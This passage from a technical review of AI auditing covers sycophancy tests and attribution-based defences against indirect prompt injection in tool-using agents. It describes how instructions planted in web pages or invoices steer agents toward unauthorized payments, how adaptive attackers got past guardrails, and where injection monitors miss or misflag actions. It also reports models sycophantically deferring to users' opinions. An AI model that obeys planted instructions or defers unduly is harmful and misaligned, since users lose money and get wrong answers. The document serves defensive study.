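From Shapira and colleagues' account, one would expect the second pattern, in which the model treats opinions as evidence but gives them too much weight. A model with the third pattern is sycophantic in effect, but the user has no special role, so training it to resist users in particular might leave the larger problem in place. The fourth pattern is the strongest evidence of sycophancy in the everyday sense, since the model discounts a stranger's guess and accepts the user's. A model with the last pattern would do well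 on a test that measured only deference.

If the remark makes no difference, the auditor can show the model the two sentences on their own, as with A and C, to check whether it understands that the remark undercuts the opinion.

Yao and colleagues have already used many of the sentences needed for this audit. In their prompts, users say that the answer "might be" B, that they picked an option at random, or that they get such questions wrong almost every time. One prompt gives the same poor record to a stranger. Mentioning a poor record needs care when a question has only two possible answers, because the choice of someone who is wrong 90 percent of the time is good evidence for the other answer. An ideal reader would therefore shift the log-odds of the suggested answer by −2.2 instead of 0. Saying that the choice came from a coin flip avoids this problem, and is also harder to mistake for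 modesty than "I am only guessing".

Changing how certain a prompt sounds is a less decisive test of sycophancy than a coin flip. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) compared six models' answers when a prompt nudged them toward a position and away from it, using phrases that ranged from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". More certain phrases generally had larger effects. They count this as sycophancy because the phrases add no facts, but some increase could be reasonable, since a confident speaker may be right more often.

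The audit needs several controls:

- **A bare mention.** Yao and colleagues include the sentence "One of the listed options is B", because merely naming an answer can make it more likely.
- **A neutral second message.** Models sometimes change their answer without any pressure. At an early stage of training, one of Huang and Cai's models had an average probability of 0.46 of dropping its first verdict after a message that expressed no view.
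- **A fixed order.** Rearranging the same text changed the rate of sycophantic responses by up to 9.9 percentage points in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

Objections such as "Are you sure?" need a separate test because they seem to work differently inside the model and state no opinion to undercut. Requests to carry out a task also need a separate test because Pander Scores rise so much for them. If the model reasons before its verdict, the auditor should generate new answers for each version of the prompt to measure the opinion's total effect.

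### Measuring warranted updating

An audit that counts only unwarranted changes gives a good score to a model that never changes its answer, so it also needs cases where the model should change. One example is the specialist column in the table. Another is a question that the model first gets wrong, followed by a correct statement from a reliable source. Shapira and colleagues found that simple measures against sycophancy, such as instructions to resist the user's views, usually reduced both warranted and unwarranted changes. Across these measures, the correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

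Models can also overcorrect. On contested yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with a position less often when Bhalla and Gligorić nudged it toward that position than when they nudged it away. Their remedy, which has the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, brought the effect of the nudges close to zero for most models but pushed Haiku further in the contrary direction. They report that the remedy didn't make models less responsive to genuine evidence. Treating a user's support for a claim as evidence *against* it is usually no better justified than giving that support too much weight.

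Auditors also can't safely reuse one model's list of revealing questions on another. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base can yield at similar average rates but on different questions. They tried to predict which questions the finished 70-billion-parameter Tülu-3 yielded on most. Predictions from its preceding training stage were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for predictions from a sibling model with the same base.

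## What attribution can show in an audit for prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are models that use tools to send messages, move money or change files. An auditor wants to know whether an agent acted for the user or for whoever planted an instruction in a web page or tool result. Attribution can measure how much that outside text contributed to the action. But harmless tool use also depends on outside text, so the measurement alone can't show whom the agent acted for.

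### A command is not evidence

Suppose the documents about the blood pressure drug include a web page containing an instruction to answer "works". The instruction gives no reason to believe that the drug works, so it doesn't support the claim. It also doesn't rebut the claim or undercut the evidence. An instruction is at most a reason to *act*, and only when it comes from someone entitled to give it. If the user gave the same instruction, perhaps to fill in a sample form, the model could reasonably follow it.

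An attacker could instead plant a report of a trial that never took place. The fake report is a supporting passage, just like A (the first trial), and a model that used it as evidence would be reasoning normally from false information. A real trial could rebut the report's conclusion, and a notice that the report is a forgery would undercut its support for that conclusion. No fact about the drug defeats the order in this way, because the proper objection to the order is that the page has no authority over the model.

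The two threats also produce different measurements. The table gives each passage's effect on the log-odds of "works", first alone and then alongside A and C (the notice about faulty instruments). It assumes a model that matches the ideal reader except that the model obeys the order.

| Passage | Label toward "the drug works" | Effect alone | Effect with A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake report of a new trial | Supporting | 2.2 | 2.2 |
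| E, the letter clearing the instruments | Neutral | 0 | 2.2 |
| Order to answer "works" | Neutral | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A passage that contains no evidence but shifts the verdict by itself is a good candidate for an injection, though someone still has to read it. The fake report doesn't show this mismatch because its label and its effect agree. An auditor has to check its claims against other sources to expose it.

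### Explaining the action instead of the reply

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on prompt injections in 2024, the injection was the highest-scoring source more than 95 percent of the time. This can help an investigator who already knows that something went wrong find the cause. It is less useful for detecting injections, because every answer has a highest-scoring source, including answers based on harmless documents.

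As with the recruiting assistants that read a doctored CV, the score also depends on the attribution target. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an invoice that contains a hidden order to transfer money. Without the order, the agent would make the transfer with probability 0.0001. Here are three ways the agent might respond, with invented numbers:

| Agent's response | Effect of the order on the reply's log-probability | Probability of the transfer with the order | Effect of the order on the transfer's log-odds |
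|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the transfer and reports it | +20 | 0.9 | 11.4 |
| Refuses and warns the user | +25 | 0.001 | 2.3 |
| Doesn't notice the order | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

An auditor who explains the replies would rank the agent that refused as the most compromised, while one who explains the transfer would rank the agent that obeyed first. The 2.3 means that the order made the transfer ten times as likely, but the agent would still almost certainly refuse. The auditor should therefore report the probability of the action along with the change.

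Some attacks only try to make the model write certain text, such as a favorable review of a paper, so there is no tool call to explain. The best output to attribute is then the verdict the attacker wanted, such as approval of a CV.

### Comparing the user's influence with that of outside text

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare two influences on the same tool call. They argue that the user's request is normally the main reason for a sensitive action, and that in a successful attack some piece of outside text takes its place. Their guardrail works as follows:

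1. The agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one with serious side effects, such as sending money. Searches and other read-only calls go ahead without a check.
2. A smaller model, whose token probabilities are available, scores the user's request and each tool result by leave-one-out.
3. The guardrail flags any tool result that scores higher than the user's request.
4. Another model removes instructions from the flagged results and tries to keep the facts. The guardrail also hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after the first flagged result, and the agent then chooses its action again.

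Each score $\bar{\Delta}$ is the drop in the tool call's log-probability when one part of the context is removed, divided by the call's length in tokens. The guardrail flags a tool result $S$ when $\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau$, where $U$ is the user's request. The margin $\tau$ is 0 by default, and raising it makes the guardrail flag more results.

Hiding the reasoning matters because an agent that has read an injection may already have written down a plan to obey it, and that plan can still influence the agent after the injection is deleted. When Kim and colleagues stopped hiding the reasoning, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29 to 1.75 percent.

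The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Across three agent models and three types of attack, 2.3 to 32.5 percent of attacks succeeded without a defense, and at most 0.62 percent succeeded with CausalArmor. The defense made harmless tasks take 22 to 30 percent longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed slightly more of these tasks with it, while completion rates for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro fell by 6 to 7 percentage points. In a harder test, where the attacker could follow the conversation and rewrite a shop's product catalog, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.9 to 3.7 percent.

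PromptArmor, another defense, has a model clean every tool result and uses no attribution. It was about as secure as CausalArmor on AgentDojo, but agents using it took longer, and their completion rate on harmless tasks was 8 to 15 points lower. Much of CausalArmor's security therefore seems to come from the cleaning, while attribution helps to avoid unnecessary cleaning.

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance of a successful attack:

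$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T M e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $M$ the number of malicious actions available. Without the outside text, the agent favors the user's action over any malicious one by at least $\beta$ in log-probability, and the cleaned text adds at least $\gamma$ to that margin. With ten steps, five malicious actions and $\beta + \gamma = 10$, the limit is 0.23 percent. But the formula assumes that the cleaning works, and it doesn't address whether comparing influences identifies attacks.

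### Weakening commands while keeping facts

Deleting a tool result removes its facts along with any instructions in it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove only the instructions. In its example, a user asks an agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob otherwise. The user has let the page's language determine whether the agent emails Alice or Bob. If the agent emails Carol instead, the page has influenced the choice of recipient in a way the user never authorized.

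They define the control effect of the outside text on a tool call $c$ as

$$\log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c),$$

where $p^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability of the call when the outside text still provides its facts but no longer steers the agent. This is the ablation effect with a different kind of edit. AttriGuard approximates it without using probabilities:

1. The agent reads the original tool results and proposes a call.
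2. Another model rewrites the results. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and it turns requests into third-person reports of what the text says.
3. The agent reads the rewritten results and chooses again, with its earlier actions held fixed.
4. If the same call appears, it goes ahead. If the agent chooses the same tool with different details, a judge model decides whether the original call fits the user's task. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks the call and warns the agent.

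None of the standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against any of the four agent models tested, but runs took about three times as long. With a milder rewriting of the tool results, 12.2 percent of attacks succeeded on one model. Keeping the original tool results also helps the agent do its real work. It completed 61.8 percent of harmless tasks when it worked only from rewritten results, compared with 70.6 percent when it had the originals.

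He and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defense worked and had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attackers succeeded in 6.6 percent of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8 percent against Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 25 to 82 percent against other leading defenses. In every successful case, the action could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. Judging such cases depends on what the user had authorized, which a test of influence can't determine.

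For the same reason, AttriGuard doesn't cover requests that leave the whole decision to outside text. If a user says "complete the to-do list in this file", every item appears to have the user's approval, whoever wrote it. He et al. excluded such cases from their tests, along with attacks that aim only at text, which removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases.

An instruction can also take effect long after the agent reads it. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) therefore runs a similar test after each new tool result and combines the evidence from neighboring steps. It keeps the user's request fixed, replaces the outside text with a cleaned version, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. No attack succeeded in its AgentDojo tests, and the agents completed an average of 76.1 percent of the users' tasks while under attack. The false alarm rate on harmless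 tasks was 2.1 to 5.2 percent.

### Adding written rules

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou et al., 2026) uses attribution to select the text that a small monitor model reads. The system finds the three places in the outside text that receive the most attention from the agent's action and extracts about 200 tokens around each. The monitor also receives the user's task, the agent's action and a list of rules, and decides whether the extracts contain an injection.

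Ten rules describe what counts as a prompt injection, such as text that tries to take control away from the user's task. Further rules for agents exempt instructions that lead to an action the user's task requires, and content from a source the user named. These rules depend on permission and origin, which an attribution score doesn't measure.

All three of these defenses reported results for Gemini 2.5 Flash against the same type of attack on AgentDojo:

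| Defense | Successful attacks, before and after | Harmless tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% |
| AttriGuard | 33.0% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% |
| AgentWatcher | 46% → 1% | 62% → 58% |

The different starting points show that the setups weren't identical, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses. AttriGuard's higher task completion may be partly chance, or an effect of its extra instruction about grouping tool calls.

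Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor without attribution, letting it read all the outside text. On AgentDojo this worked equally well, with at most 1 percent of attacks succeeding either way. Attribution helped more with long documents. Averaged over six sets of them, direct attacks succeeded about 6 percent of the time when the monitor read everything and 3 percent when it read the extracts. When the extracts were chosen by simple average attention, the rate was about 8 percent, worse than with no attribution, so poor attribution can leave an injection out of the text the monitor reads.

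Reading also introduces its own errors. In one harmless test, the user asked the agent to buy a set of pencils, and the inbox contained an email from Alice asking for a light bulb. The monitor flagged Alice's request as an injection, though a person might consider it just a request the agent shouldn't act on yet.

### One payment from two sources

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when outside text has a large and entirely proper influence. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. In one version, the user includes Alice's account number. In the other, the agent gets the number from a banking tool. The user has authorized the same transfer both times, but in the second version the agent couldn't make it without the tool.

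They built 24 matched cases like this one, divided evenly among sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Within each case, they changed only the source of one necessary value. They scored each action with CausalArmor's published measure, which they had to reconstruct because no code was available. The score is the user's influence minus the outside text's influence, so an action with a lower score looks more like an attack.

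The score fell in all 24 cases with both scoring models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.01 with Gemma 3 12B. Support from the user went down and support from the tool went up. Almost all of the change came from the value that had moved (99.7 percent with Llama and 96.4 percent with Gemma). The score was therefore working properly as a measure of influence.

They then changed the action to one the user had *not* authorized, for instance by sending the money to Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorized action scored lower than the authorized one that used the tool, by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. Moving the account number earlier had changed the score about twice as much as redirecting the payment did.

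A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the transfer takes 20 tokens, of which one is the recipient's name and eight are the digits of the account number. Without its source, the name would have a probability of 0.01 and each digit a probability of 0.1. With the source in the context, each is almost certain. The name then contributes ln(100)/20, or 0.23 per token, and the number contributes 8 × ln(10)/20, or 0.92. Ignoring the other tokens gives these scores:

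| Transfer | Support from the user | Support from the tool result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Alice, with the number from the user | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |
| To Alice, with the number from the tool | 0.23 | 0.92 | −0.69 |
| To Mallory, as ordered in the tool result | 0 | 1.15 | −1.15 |

Moving the number lowers the score by 1.84, while changing the recipient lowers it by 0.46. The score mostly reflects how much hard-to-guess text a source supplied, and an account number contains far more of it than a name does. The choice of recipient matters most to the user, but it takes up only one token.

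In the real results, moving the value changed the score more than removing authorization did in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma. The unauthorized action looked more like an attack in 17 cases with Llama and 23 with Gemma. Ahad and colleagues supplied the unauthorized actions themselves, so these figures show how the score responds to such actions, not how often agents take them.

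The pattern also appears outside invented cases. In 25 harmless benchmark tasks with 29 privileged actions, the user's influence was larger in 75 percent of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, and in 17 percent of cases where the agent had to look it up. The sample is small and doesn't show how common such lookups are in practice.

### From a score to a blocked payment

A guardrail needs a cut-off to turn the score into a decision. Ahad and colleagues tried every possible cut-off on their matched cases. The table shows the share of actions flagged at CausalArmor's default cut-off and at the most sensitive cut-off that flagged no authorized action.

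| Scoring model and cut-off | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, default | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama, no false alarms | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma, default | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma, no false alarms | 0% | 37.5% |

No cut-off separated the two groups well. At the default cut-off, moving the value from the user to the tool turned an approval into a flag in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma. The move never turned a flag into an approval.

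They also tested AgentWatcher on the matched cases. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 4 of the 24 authorized actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorized ones, so the rules helped. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 24 actions of each kind, probably because its prompt tells it to report any injection in the text even if the agent didn't obey. A flag could therefore correctly detect an injection even when the action was authorized, but the system would still cancel that action. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16 percent to zero, but completed tasks fell from 60 to 28 percent, a far larger loss than Wang and colleagues found.

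AttriGuard's results depended on which check an action reached. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on authorized actions and 240 times on unauthorized ones:

| What happened | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Went ahead automatically because the same call reappeared | 70 | 138 |
| Reached the judge model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 | 87 |

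The judge blocked 85 percent of the unauthorized actions that reached it, compared with 66 percent of the authorized ones. But more than half of the unauthorized actions never reached it, so AttriGuard blocked only 36.3 percent of unauthorized actions overall, compared with 47.1 percent of authorized ones. This difference could be due to chance, as the 95 percent interval runs from 36.3 points lower for unauthorized actions to 14.6 points higher. Ahad and colleagues couldn't establish why so many unauthorized actions reappeared after the rewriting.

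There is still a reasonable case for using attribution to detect attacks. Unauthorized actions scored as more attack-like on average with both scoring models, so the signal does respond to attacks. CausalArmor responds to a flag by cleaning the tool result rather than refusing the action, so the payment can still go ahead if the cleaning preserves Alice's account number. In a check of 26 harmless decisions, the reconstructed version raised a false alarm on 18 and added about 2.4 seconds to each. These false alarms and delays are a nuisance, but they don't show that any task failed.

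AttriGuard also did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish their work. They ran 14 ordinary tasks repeatedly, with and without the defense. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The outcome the user had authorized occurred in 38 runs without the defense and 47 with it, though that gain could be due to chance. When there was no conflict, the authorized outcome became somewhat less common with the defense, falling from 41 to 35 runs with no added text and from 60 to 52 with text that agreed with the user. They had predicted the reverse, that AttriGuard would reduce authorized outcomes more when the outside text conflicted with the user than when it agreed.

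In the conflict runs, AttriGuard stopped 13 unauthorized actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also stopped nine authorized actions, and the agent recovered in none of those runs. Ordinary measures of task success can miss such failures. In this experiment, 13 of the 420 runs passed the benchmark's check even though the authorized outcome hadn't occurred.

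On this evidence, influence is a good reason to inspect a tool result and a poor reason to refuse an action.

### Checking permission, origin and content

An auditor needs three things besides an influence score. *Authorization* is what the user permitted, including the recipient and amount of any payment. *Provenance* is where each part of the action came from, such as the bank's own records or an email from a stranger. *Content* is what the outside text contains, including whether it includes instructions and whether its claims are true.

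| Case | Influence of the outside text on the transfer | What distinguishes the case |
|---|---|---|
| A banking tool supplies Alice's number | High | The user chose Alice, and the number is correct |
| A web page orders a payment to Mallory | High | The user never authorized Mallory |
| A record gives a false number for Alice | High | The number doesn't match a trusted source |
| The agent reports the order and refuses | Low, or no transfer to explain | The outside text contains an order |

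The third case is false evidence, so a defense that checks only for commands could miss it. He et al. acknowledge that causal attribution can't verify whether delegated content is authentic.

Strictly enforcing authorization can also make an agent slower and less able to complete harmless tasks. CaMeL, a system that plans an agent's actions before the agent reads any outside text, stopped every attack in He and colleagues' tests. But with CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38.0 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 57.6 percent without a defense, and runs took an average of 165 seconds instead of 11. Many useful tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something.

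Attribution could still help apply these checks if it scored each part of an action separately. In the invented transfer, the recipient's name has a log-probability effect of 4.6, which comes from the user when the money goes to Alice and from the web page when it goes to Mallory. Looking up the account number doesn't change this, because that number gets its own score of 18.4. An auditor could then require the recipient to come from the user and let the account number come from the bank. None of these studies tested such a rule. Someone would also have to decide which parts of each action the user must control, which depends on what the user asked for.
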